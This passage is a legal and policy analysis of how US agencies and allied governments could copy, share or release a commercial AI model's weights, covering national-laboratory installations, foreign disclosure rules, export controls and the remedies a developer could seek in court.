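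At first, researchers used the model for many kinds of science. Then the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network so that they could use it for weapons research. Vox dates the move to August, but the laboratory's August 28 announcement says "earlier this year", which suggests a somewhat earlier date. By then o3 was running there, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which listed plutonium aging and guardrails against biological threats among its subjects. NNSA (2025), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, published almost the same text.

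Triad National Security manages the laboratory, and its staff run Venado. Triad is a private company formed by the research nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. OpenAI's weights therefore physically went to a contractor, although the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, called Venado "a government computing resource".

Every public account describes researchers at the three laboratories sharing one installation at Los Alamos, which they reach from their own desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT. No account describes a copy of the weights at Livermore or Sandia, and shared use does not require one. The laboratories may have made copies without announcing them, since the work is classified. The Los Alamos installation is good evidence that the government will put a commercial model's weights in a contractor-run laboratory, but not that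 the weights were then copied to other laboratories.

One installation under a single operator can contain many working copies. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with a graphics processor. If each superchip has about 96 gigabytes of fast memory, one copy of Model M would fill 11 of them, and the machine could hold 2,560 ÷ 11 ≈ 232 copies at once, or slightly fewer after allowing for working memory. A license that allowed "one copy" without addressing this would either be useless to the laboratory or lead to a dispute about what the parties meant, so it would be better for the license to name the machine.

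Moving Venado cut off a number of unclassified research projects, according to Vox. That was a big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for summer 2026, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. A model on a classified machine cannot easily serve scientists without clearances, so an unclassified machine needs its own copy of the weights. The accounts do not say which models the new machines would run. To put o3 on a second machine, the laboratory would presumably have had to go back to OpenAI. If it held Model M on terms that let the government reproduce the weights, it could copy them to the second machine itself.

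Another installation would also give thieves another target. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the laboratories' classified weapons systems are on closed networks but not immune to attack, and that the research systems around them are more exposed. It describes unreleased weights as high-value targets. A copy of Model M on an unclassified science machine would be easier to steal than the one on Venado.

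### The three laboratories' own model

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have also built a prototype model, Chandler, together, and they do pass its weights back and forth. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes how they trained it.

Each laboratory has specialized data that it cannot easily share with the others. The three laboratories therefore used federated learning, which leaves the data where it is and moves the weights instead. Each laboratory trains the model on its own data for one round, called an epoch. Software then averages the three updated sets of weights, parameter by parameter. The laboratories receive the merged weights and start the next round.

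The o3 weights stay on one machine at Los Alamos, which users from three laboratories share. With Chandler, each laboratory needs a complete working copy at every training round, because it cannot train a model through a chat interface. The laboratories can share these copies easily because no outside developer's trade secrets are at stake. Computing executives at the three laboratories signed a single memorandum of understanding covering data management and the transfer of weights.

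Moving weights does not fully protect the data, because the model can memorize and repeat it. The laboratories are still researching how to prevent this. If they trained the model on classified files, as NNSA wants to do, the merged weights would raise the same classification problems as any retrained copy.

Chandler gives the laboratories a reason to ask for Model M's weights. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said that commercial language models often answer questions about the laboratories' work poorly because they were not trained on the relevant data. Retraining Model M on that data would be an obvious remedy. If the laboratories did this the way they trained Chandler, both Livermore and Sandia would need the weights, and each would have a much stronger need to know than a scientist who only wants answers from the model.

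The memorandum would not be enough to let the laboratories exchange Model M's weights. Triad runs Los Alamos, a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, and a third company runs Livermore, so the weights would pass between private operators. Their executives can agree to exchange a model the laboratories made, but for Model M they would also need the Energy Department's approval and a license covering all three sites. If the license named only Los Alamos, the developer would have grounds to object to the first exchange.

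## Release to allied governments

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all work for the Energy Department, and American courts have power over the companies that run them. But American law can't control what a foreign government does with a copy of Model M on its own territory, so the main limits are whatever that government promised the United States before receiving the copy.

The argument's third premise, that the executive can approve release to allies, is close to true for ordinary military secrets. It is weaker for a company's trade secrets, because Defense Department policy normally requires the owner's consent or a statute.

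### Access, joint tests and copies

An ally can use or test a model without receiving its weights. British officials might type questions into Model M on a system that the Defense Department runs. British and American agencies might also test a model together, which they can often do through an interface. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026) describes a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in July 2026. The assessment came out four days before the developer's deadline for publishing the weights, so the testers probably did not have them.

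Giving an ally its own copy of the weights is a much bigger step than demonstrating the model. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (Intelligence Community Directive 403) defines "disclosure" as revealing classified intelligence to a foreign recipient without providing a copy to keep, and "release" as providing one. The Defense Department uses "disclosure" for both, so Pentagon approval to disclose Model M could refer to either a demonstration or a copy of the weights.

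The public disputes between Washington and its allies in 2026 were about access and testing, not copies of the weights.

### How the Defense Department approves a release

If the Department classifies Model M, the weights become classified military information, and the National Disclosure Policy applies. The Department gives the policy's text only to officials who need it, but it reproduces the criteria in the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), known as Directive 5230.11. A release must meet all of them:

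- It is consistent with US foreign policy toward the recipient.
- It is consistent with US military security, even if the technology later leaks.
- The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
- The United States gets a benefit at least equal to the value of what it gives.
- The release includes only what its purpose requires.

The last criterion is the hardest for weights to meet. If the British government wants help finding software flaws, it needs Model M's answers, not the model itself. The directive also tells officials who approve an equipment sale to hand over operating instructions but withhold research data and production know-how. They can't divide Model M that way, because an ally needs the same file to run the model as to retrain it.

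GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) describes how the process works for arms sales to other governments:

1. The ally makes a request, by formal letter or through officials at the US embassy.
2. The military department that owns the technology assigns a specialist, often a foreign disclosure officer, who looks for an existing policy or precedent. This can take from a few days to a year.
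3. If there is one, the request goes to the agency that runs foreign military sales for final approval.
4. If there isn't, the department can refuse, adopt a new policy if it has the authority, or send the request to specialized review bodies, any of which can block it.
5. If the release would need an exception to the National Disclosure Policy, an interagency committee has 10 days to review it. The Secretary of Defense and the deputy secretary can also grant exceptions themselves.

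All of these people work for the executive branch. They still slow the process down, and GAO found that no single office controls it. But later releases of Model M would be much easier to get than the first. One official estimated that over 70 percent of cases continue existing sales, which officers approve under existing policy. Once Britain had Model M, its request for the next version would look like one of these cases.

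Officials can also speed up reviews. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they finished some within hours and others, which would normally have taken a year, within weeks. The Department has since been reforming the process to make it faster, and by May 2026 it had completed 26 of 33 planned changes.

An exception allows a US commander, during actual or imminent hostilities, to disclose information classified up to Top Secret to an actively participating allied force if combined operations require it. The commander then reports the disclosure, and the committee's chair decides whether to limit any further disclosure. That works for daily intelligence reports, because the chair can stop the next one, but an ally that received model weights would already have the complete model.

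If the Department left Model M unclassified, the National Disclosure Policy would not apply. Officials would instead rely on a Department instruction on international technology transfers, which GAO lists separately and which covers commercial technology with military uses.

### Copies that contain intelligence

Directive 403 applies to classified national intelligence, so it would matter for M-2, the copy that the NSA retrained on its own reports. ODNI issued the directive in March 2013, but it became public only in October 2015 (Aftergood 2015, *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence*). Under the directive, officials should share intelligence for a specific purpose and generally for a limited time. They have no obvious way to enforce a time limit on a file that the ally can copy.

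Markings on the intelligence determine who must approve a release:

- "REL TO", followed by a list of countries, means that an agency holding the item may release it to those countries without asking the agency that produced it.
- "RELIDO" leaves the decision to a disclosure officer at whichever agency holds the item.
- "NOFORN" rules out foreign recipients.

Officials treat an unmarked item created since June 28, 2010 as if it were marked RELIDO. If the NSA forgot to mark M-2, a disclosure officer at the FBI's intelligence branch could therefore release it to Britain without asking the NSA. If M-2 were under originator control, the FBI would have to ask, and the NSA would normally answer within seven working days and explain any refusal in writing. The director of national intelligence settles disputes. Only government officials may make these decisions, so a contractor such as the operator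 of Los Alamos cannot.

ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* adds that officials may not release intelligence if doing so would break US law. For example, intelligence derived from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can go to a foreign government only if the Act or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court permits it. If the NSA's reports included such material, and M-2 could reproduce it, the executive branch could not approve M-2's release alone. This limit protects the people under surveillance, and the Department could avoid it by sending the original Model M.

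### What Five Eyes membership grants

The Five Eyes partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share more intelligence with one another than with anyone else. The partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States on signals intelligence, the interception and decoding of communications. A commercial model that the Defense Department obtained from its developer is not a product of that work, so the agreement gives Britain no obvious claim to it.

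Membership in the Five Eyes makes approval easier because officials already know that a partner can protect secrets, and they can use a standard marking that lists all five countries. But someone still has to decide to apply the marking, and Directive 403 does not exempt the partners from that decision.

In June 2026, the five countries' intelligence agencies urged governments and companies to "act now" against AI-assisted hacking, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency that drew on CNN. The Trump administration had just ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its most advanced models for foreign nationals, including those of the four partner countries.

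### The company's consent

A rule in Directive 5230.11 helps Model M's developer. It gives officials no authority to disclose a private firm's proprietary information without the firm's consent, unless "relevant legislation" authorizes the disclosure. The rule covers trade secrets and applies to both classified and unclassified information.

A developer consents if it signs a license that allows release, such as one granting government-purpose rights, which cover transfers to foreign governments. A developer that delivered Model M under protest has not consented, so the Department would need a statute authorizing release. The Trade Secrets Act also requires one, but the directive makes the requirement harder for officials to overlook because it is in their own rules.

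The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the government's best candidate for legal authority to release model weights to allies. Its definition of national defense includes military assistance to foreign nations, so the president could argue that he may allocate a copy of Model M to Britain just as he may allocate steel for British ships. As with sharing between agencies, this argument is much stronger if the order names the recipient.

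The Department might also sell Model M under the Arms Export Control Act, the main statute on arms sales. The developer would argue that a power to sell military equipment does not include a power to sell a company's secrets, and the government would reply that most modern weapons contain such secrets. Congress gets advance notice of sales above a set value and can pass a resolution to block one, though the president can veto the resolution.

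The third premise therefore needs qualifying, because the executive can approve release to allies only if the developer has agreed or Congress has authorized it. Whether the Defense Production Act counts as authorization is unsettled.

### Why export controls bind companies more than the government

If the developer itself wanted to send Model M's weights to London, it would have to check two sets of export rules. The State Department's rules cover weapons and military technical data. The Commerce Department's rules cover most other goods and technology, including commercial products with military uses. A commercial model would normally fall under Commerce's rules, but a classified version could fall under the State Department's, because the list of controlled weapons has a catch-all category for classified items.

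The government needs an export license less often than a private exporter does. Under 22 CFR 126.4, transfers of military items by or for a US agency do not need a license in a range of circumstances. Under 15 CFR 740.11, Commerce makes a similar exception for US agencies and those acting for them, and also allows some exports to agencies of cooperating governments. Because both exceptions extend to those acting for an agency, a cloud company that hosts Model M could send the weights abroad on the Department's instructions without applying for its own license.

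Since 2024, another exemption, 22 CFR 126.7, has let approved companies and agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia exchange most military items without a license. It supports AUKUS, the three countries' defense partnership, so it does not cover Canada or New Zealand. It also excludes a list of sensitive technologies.

These exemptions remove the need for a license, so a developer can't rely on export controls to keep the government from sending its model abroad. They don't require anyone to share anything, and because they are regulations, they can't override a statute such as the Trade Secrets Act.

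The US currently has no general export control aimed at model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration created one for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The same rule also limited chip exports and sorted countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on the group of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and had not replaced it as of August 2026 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

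Commerce can still restrict a particular company by sending it a letter that requires a license, as it did to Anthropic in June. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the legal basis for treating access to a hosted model as an export is disputed. A letter about weights would have a clearer legal basis, since sending a file to another country is plainly an export. The government could therefore forbid a developer to give its weights to Britain and then send Britain the Department's copy.

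### How Congress treats nuclear secrets

Congress has imposed much stricter conditions on sharing nuclear weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off nearly all exchange with Britain, although British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Britain regained substantial access only in 1958, after Congress amended the law and the two governments signed an agreement.

The current provision, 42 U.S.C. 2164, lets the president authorize sharing Restricted Data with an ally for listed purposes, such as defense planning. The president must find that the cooperation will promote the common defense and security without putting it at unreasonable risk. The two governments must also have an agreement for cooperation, which the president normally submits to Congress for 60 days before it takes effect. Congress can reject the agreement during that time.

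The rules for a copy of Model M therefore depend heavily on what an agency has trained it on:

| Copy of the model | Who approves release to an ally | Who outside the executive has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified Model M | Defense Department officials | The developer, if release needs its consent |
| Classified Model M | Defense Department disclosure officials; the interagency committee or the Secretary for exceptions | The developer, if release needs its consent |
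| A copy retrained on intelligence reports | The agency that produced the reports, if it has required prior approval; the director of national intelligence in a dispute | The developer, as above; the surveillance court, for some material |
| A copy retrained on nuclear weapons designs | The president, under an agreement for cooperation | The developer, as above; Congress, when it reviews the agreement |

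Congress could write a similar rule for frontier weights. It would have to define which models the rule covers, which is harder than defining a weapon design, and the definition would soon be out of date. The 10²⁶ threshold would miss a smaller model with the same abilities. But the nuclear law shows that Congress can control sharing with even the closest ally, and can do so country by country instead of approving every document.

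### What binds the ally afterwards

Before receiving classified military information, an ally must accept minimum conditions, usually through a standing security agreement with the United States. It must promise to protect the information about as well as the United States does, use it only for the agreed purpose and report any leak. Under the third-party rule, it must also promise not to pass the information to a third country without written permission from the US agency it originated from. The Arms Export Control Act requires a similar promise for items the United States sells to allies under it.

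If Britain received Model M, the third-party rule would bar it from giving a copy to France. Directive 5230.11 applies the rule to a "third-country government, organization, or person", which does not include a British contractor. Britain could therefore give the weights to its own cleared companies, as long as they had an official need and used the weights for the agreed purpose. It could also put them on servers run by an American cloud company, which might compete with the developer. The directive lets the United States add special terms, so American negotiators could specify which machines may hold the weights or require Britain to ask before using contractors.

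The developer would have less protection against an allied government's contractors than it has against American ones. The Defense Department's standard nondisclosure clause lets the developer sue an American contractor that misuses its software, but a British contractor would have signed a British contract.

An ally's disclosure laws are a smaller risk. Britain's freedom of information law has exemptions for trade secrets and for confidential information from other governments, so a member of the public would be very unlikely to get the weights. Courts are less predictable. In 2010, the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish a summary of American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantanamo detainee, over the government's objection that the United States had supplied it in confidence. The court relied partly on the fact that an American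 judge had already published similar findings, and Parliament later restricted such orders. A judge would have far less reason to publish a model's weights, but the case shows that a court can force an allied government to break a promise of confidentiality.

No court is likely to enforce the promises between the two governments. Governments normally settle disputes under these agreements by talking to each other, and the developer is not a party to them. The ally must let American security experts visit, but only when it suits both sides. The visits are for reviewing each other's security policies, not for counting copies of the weights.

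The main sanction is that the United States can stop sharing. Britain relies heavily on American intelligence, so the threat is serious and probably deters any open breach. It does little to stop copies from spreading among British agencies, which may not be a breach.

### Restrictions on foreign access in 2026

The administration spent much of 2026 limiting which AI models allies could use. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the department reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities.

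The government made no exception for allies at first. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments had begun to doubt they could depend on the United States.

The full restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for the more specialized model. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model on July 1, with tighter safeguards. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the White House lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to these safeguards.

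AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, has routinely tested leading American models before release, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report that Mint summarizes. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

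Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, which it said was available only to a set of US organizations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. But AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee. If the official described the policy accurately, either US agencies had tested Astra first or the policy was newer than he implied.

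The September request was about who tests first and did not permanently ban British testing. Still, these events make a release of Model M to Britain look unlikely for now, since a government that wants to test models before its ally does would probably not share the weights early. But the June order bound Anthropic and the request was addressed to companies, so neither stops the Defense Department from releasing its own copy if the president changes his mind.

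### The case for sharing weights with allies

The best argument for giving allies their own copies of the weights is that they could otherwise lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that the June order showed how quickly one government can cut off everyone else's access. A British agency with the weights on its own servers could keep using the model during a dispute with Washington or a cut in communications.

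Refusing allies also gives them a reason to build or buy something else. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Brookings argues that the June order had a similar effect on governments already interested in "AI sovereignty", meaning control over their own AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios the order showed that decision makers no longer cared about the thinking behind the administration's program to export American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

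Allies can also turn to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On a test of writing exploits for 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models achieved about 20 times. An ally that used Kimi K3 instead of American weights would therefore have a noticeably weaker model, but American officials could not switch it off.

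There are several ways to share weights with allies without a military release. The Biden administration's rule would have let companies place advanced weights in close allied countries with few restrictions, which would have left the choice to the developer. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. He thinks this would be more legitimate and secure than leaving the work to companies or to one country, but concedes that building such institutions could take years or decades.

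A developer could also license its weights directly to an allied government. The license could name the permitted machines and contractors, and it would give the developer a contract it could enforce, which a release between governments would not. The developer would need US approval if export controls applied to the model. This is probably the best arrangement available to a developer that expects its weights to reach Britain anyway.

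### The case against

A copy in Britain is one more target for thieves, and the United States can't take the copy back. If Britain leaked an intelligence report, the damage would be limited to that report, but a thief who got Model M would have all of its abilities, including the hacking abilities that led the government to restrict Anthropic's models.

The argument from dependence also supports measures short of giving allies a copy of the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski propose negotiated guarantees of access, which would protect allies against a sudden cutoff without creating more copies. But the government that gives a guarantee can break it. An ally would trust a guarantee more if it were written into a treaty or statute, or if the model ran on servers in the ally's territory under American custody, though the United States could still switch off those servers.

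Access to a model without a copy of its weights seems to be enough for most of the uses allies have described, including testing and ordinary cyber defense. Allies have the strongest case for a copy when they must work on a closed network, retrain the model on secrets they won't share with the United States, or keep fighting after losing their connection. These are military and intelligence uses, where the executive has the most freedom to approve a release and the developer is least likely to hear about it.

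## What a company could claim in court

Once the Defense Department had Model M, the developer could ask a court to stop further copying or to make the government pay for the copies it had made. Federal district courts can stop unlawful agency action under the Administrative Procedure Act but cannot award damages under it. Large money claims over contracts or property go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can almost never order an agency to stop doing something.

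The fourth premise, that a company can only win money afterwards, is too strong, as Chrysler's suit showed. But most of the claims a developer would think of first lead only to money or to no remedy.

### Why an ordinary trade-secret suit fails

If a rival stole the weights, the developer would sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue over conduct that was already a federal crime. The criminal provisions, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, fit onward sharing well because they cover anyone who copies, transmits or conveys a trade secret without authorization and with the required intent. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 15 if the offender knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Read literally, the 15-year provision could cover an official who sent Model M to Britain without authority.

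However, 18 U.S.C. 1833 exempts "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity of the United States" from prosecution and private suits under these provisions. The developer could answer that a transfer that violates the Trade Secrets Act is not "otherwise lawful". That seems right, but it would not be enough to win damages, because nobody can sue the federal government for damages unless Congress has clearly consented, and it did not do so in the 2016 law.

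A contractor is not a governmental entity, so if a cloud host copied Model M to improve its own product, the developer could sue it under the 2016 law for damages and a court order. If the host made the copy on the Department's instructions, it would argue that the activity was the government's. It could also cite section 707 of the DPA, which shields people from damages for what they do to comply with a DPA order.

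The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over some wrongs by its employees. In 2005, the federal appeals court in Washington let the drug maker Jerome Stevens pursue a claim under the act because the Food and Drug Administration had put the company's trade secrets on its website. A developer could try the same claim if officials sent out the weights without authority. It would first have to file a claim with the agency, and it could win only money.

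### Copying as a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets if state law treats them as property.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. The agency planned to use the data in judging rivals' applications and to disclose some of it publicly. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the Court divided the data by the date Monsanto submitted it.

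| Date of submission | What the law promised Monsanto | Would later use or disclosure be a taking? | Closest case for Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing specific; only the Trade Secrets Act applied | No | Weights delivered voluntarily with no written promise |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA would not disclose designated trade secrets, or use them for a rival without consent | Yes, if it broke the promise and Monsanto did not receive adequate payment | Weights delivered under a written limit on copying |
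| After September 30, 1978 | Exclusive use for 10 years at most; the public could see much of the safety data | No | Weights delivered under a license that allows sharing |

The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the EPA would keep the data to itself. For the oldest data, it thought the Trade Secrets Act created no such expectation, because the Act punishes only unauthorized disclosure. The Court saw a substantial chance that the government would one day decide to disclose data from an industry that had long attracted public concern. The Act gave even less assurance that the agency would not use the data internally, and internal use is closer to what the Department would do with Model M.

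Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with the majority about the oldest data. She thought publishing it would be a taking, and she wanted the trial court to find out what Monsanto had expected about use between agencies. Her opinion isn't the law, but it is more useful than the majority's to a developer with no written promise.

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and kept submitting data because it wanted to sell pesticides. The Court saw this as a voluntary exchange. A developer that signs a license for "any lawful use" would have the same weakness in its claim, at least if a court read the phrase to include sharing the weights.

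The government's explicit promise decided the case for the data from 1972 to 1978. If the Department had promised in writing to keep one copy of Model M and then made fifty, the developer could rely on this part of the ruling. However, the promise to Monsanto was in a statute, and a promise to a developer would probably be in a contract. The government would argue that the developer should sue for breach of contract instead, and courts often agree. This might not matter to the developer, since it would be seeking money in either case.

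None of the three periods in *Monsanto* matches a compelled transfer. Monsanto could have stayed out of the pesticide business, whereas a developer that refuses a DPA order risks prosecution. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the share of their crop it made them set aside. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* because selling raisins is not a special benefit the government grants in return for property. The same is true of selling AI, so a developer would have a strong claim to payment for the copy the order demanded.

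A DPA order would normally come with a price, so the main dispute would be over later copies. The government would argue that it had already paid for the file and that the developer had always known about the DPA. The developer could respond, citing *Monsanto*, that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, and that the owner loses its property once others may use the secret. The Court also considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its own data, so the Department couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the developer still has the weights.

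The amount of the loss would depend on who receives the weights. The Court found that the value of Monsanto's secrets lay in the advantage they gave it over competitors. A copy at the NSA might cost the developer a sale there but would not help a rival, while a copy on a competing AI company's servers could cost the developer far more. The developer couldn't object that a transfer to a competitor served a private purpose, because the Court accepted a scheme that most directly benefited Monsanto's competitors.

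A developer that receives a DPA order should therefore ask for a written promise about copying, even if it is contesting the order. It should also request confidentiality under section 705(d). Like the 1972 pesticide law, that clause lets the company designate what is secret, but the president can lift the confidentiality, so a court would probably give it less weight than the promise to Monsanto.

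### Payment for patents and copyright

Congress has made it easier to claim payment for patents and copyrights than for trade secrets. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, an owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" when the government uses a patented invention or infringes a copyright without permission. The owner can't get an injunction, so the government can in effect license the work to itself and dispute the compensation later.

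The section also covers contractors that act for the government with its authorization or consent. If the Department told a cloud company to copy Model M, the developer would have to bring its infringement claim against the United States and couldn't use copyright law to stop the cloud company.

Section 1498 doesn't apply to claims that arise in a foreign country. A copy that a US official makes on a server in Virginia and sends to London might be covered, but copies that British officials then make in London would not be. A copyright owner can recover only for infringements in the three years before it sues. The time an agency spends considering a written claim for payment doesn't count toward the three years, so a developer that suspects copying has reason to file one early.

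Copyright protection for weights is doubtful. American copyright protects original work by human authors, and a computer sets the trillion numbers in Model M automatically. The developer could say that its engineers chose the training material, the design and the goals, and that the weights reflect those choices. It could also argue that weights count as a computer program, which copyright law defines to include instructions that a computer uses "indirectly". The government would reply that choosing a process is different from writing its output, and that copyright doesn't protect processes. The government seems to have the better argument about the weights, though no court appears to have settled the question. The developer would have a stronger claim over the ordinary software that runs the model, if it delivered that software with the weights and the Department copied both.

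A patent helps the developer only if it covers how the model works. Running each copy might then count as using the invention, in which case the government would owe the developer money.

If weights turn out not to be copyrightable, the developer loses its copyright claim but keeps its argument under the Trade Secrets Act. Even if they are copyrightable, section 1498 makes a suit for damages the only remedy just for infringement, so the developer could still ask a district court to stop a disclosure that the Trade Secrets Act forbids.

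### How a court might price extra copies

The closest precedent for mass copying inside the Defense Department is a Navy case, *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025). Judge Leonard Stark of the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, described how the copying happened.

Bitmanagement, a German company, made BS Contact Geo, a program for viewing three-dimensional graphics. The Navy used it to look at virtual models of its bases. In 2008 the Navy got 100 licenses, each for one computer. In 2012 the parties switched to a license that let the Navy install the program anywhere, as long as no more than 20 people used it at once. A tracking program called Flexera was supposed to enforce the limit. Starting in 2013, the Navy made the software available on more than 429,000 computers, and Flexera didn't work.

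Bitmanagement sued in July 2016. The trial court ruled for the Navy, finding that the company's conduct had given the Navy an implied license to make the copies. In 2021 the appeals court agreed about the license but held that the copying infringed the copyright because the Navy had broken the license's central condition, which was to have working tracking.

Bitmanagement wanted $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The trial court instead asked what license the two sides would have agreed on just before the infringement began. It found that they would have priced the software mainly by use:

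- 597 × $200 = $119,400 for individual users
- 100 × $350 = $35,000 for licenses that many people could share
- $119,400 + $35,000 = $154,400 in total

The award came to about 36 cents a copy. The appeals court upheld it in January 2025, eight and a half years after Bitmanagement sued. The trial court had noted that the company's revenue was falling by about half each year and that the Navy would have had the stronger bargaining position. The trial judge was attracted to the idea that the Navy should pay for the convenience of having the program on so many machines, but Bitmanagement had never estimated what that convenience was worth.

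In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), a case about military health records, the Federal Circuit considered a license that let the government run a program called TETRA on 64 processor cores and make one backup copy. A contractor adapting the program made thousands of copies. The trial court found that the government had exceeded its license by 290,334 cores and 171,421 user seats. 4DD would have received between $3 billion and $5 billion at the prices in earlier deals and listings, but the trial court awarded about $12.7 million.

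In July 2026, the Federal Circuit agreed that a court may imagine a negotiation even when the parties had already set a price for the same software. But it sent the award back because the trial judge had assumed that the negotiators knew the project would later fail. It also ruled out punitive damages against the government. 4DD then asked for a rehearing, according to Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026).

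A court could price Model M the same way, although takings law would apply instead of copyright law if weights aren't copyrightable. Suppose the developer quotes $40 million a year for one installation. The Department pays for one, then makes 50 more copies and keeps them for a year, running five and storing 45 as backups.

| Method | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for every copy | 50 × $40 million | $2 billion |
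| Pay mainly for use | 5 × $40 million = $200 million, halved by a volume discount; plus 20 percent of the result for the backups | $120 million |

These prices are invented, but the 20 percent fee for backups comes from the 4DD trial court. The result could be much lower if the judge applied the developer's ordinary access rate to the amount of text the five copies had processed.

A leading AI developer would bargain from a stronger position than Bitmanagement. The government could still point to competing models, because the Federal Circuit let the trial court consider a cheaper product that did only some of what TETRA did. It could also argue that both sides would have expected Model M to be outdated within a year or so. Negotiators could have foreseen this, unlike the cancellation of TETRA.

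The developer can best protect itself by stating in the license that each copy costs a set fee, whether or not anyone uses it. An appeals court in Ohio relied on a similar term in 2007 when it made a software company's customer pay for unused copies. The developer should also write down what a standby copy is worth to an agency that needs the model on a closed network, because Bitmanagement lost that point when it had no figure to support it. Neither step guarantees payment per copy. 4DD's license also had strict limits and set prices, but 4DD was not paid per copy.

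Even a large award might not discourage the officials who made the copies. The Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, pays most judgments against the United States. An agency normally has to repay the fund after losing an ordinary contract dispute, but not after losing a takings or copyright infringement case.

### Asking a court to stop the copying

A developer that wants to stop the copying would sue in district court, as Chrysler did, and argue that each transfer violates the Trade Secrets Act.

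The government would probably first argue that a developer's suit is a contract dispute that belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar argument in 1982, when Megapulse, a maker of radio-navigation equipment, tried to stop the Coast Guard from releasing technical data. The court let Megapulse rely on the Trade Secrets Act even though it also had a contract. The government now has newer support for its argument, because the Supreme Court issued emergency orders in 2025 steering disputes over canceled federal grants toward the Court of Federal Claims. A developer should therefore base its case on the Trade Secrets Act and say as little as possible about its license.

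The government would also cite *Monsanto*, in which the Supreme Court held that, because Monsanto could sue for money, the trial judge should not have blocked the EPA from using the pesticide law. But Congress had authorized what the EPA was doing. Monsanto objected that the government hadn't paid, and a suit for money could remedy that. A developer that says Congress never authorized the sharing has a different complaint, because money doesn't make an unauthorized disclosure lawful. This distinction seems sound, but it depends on the developer not relying on the Fifth Amendment when it asks for a court order.

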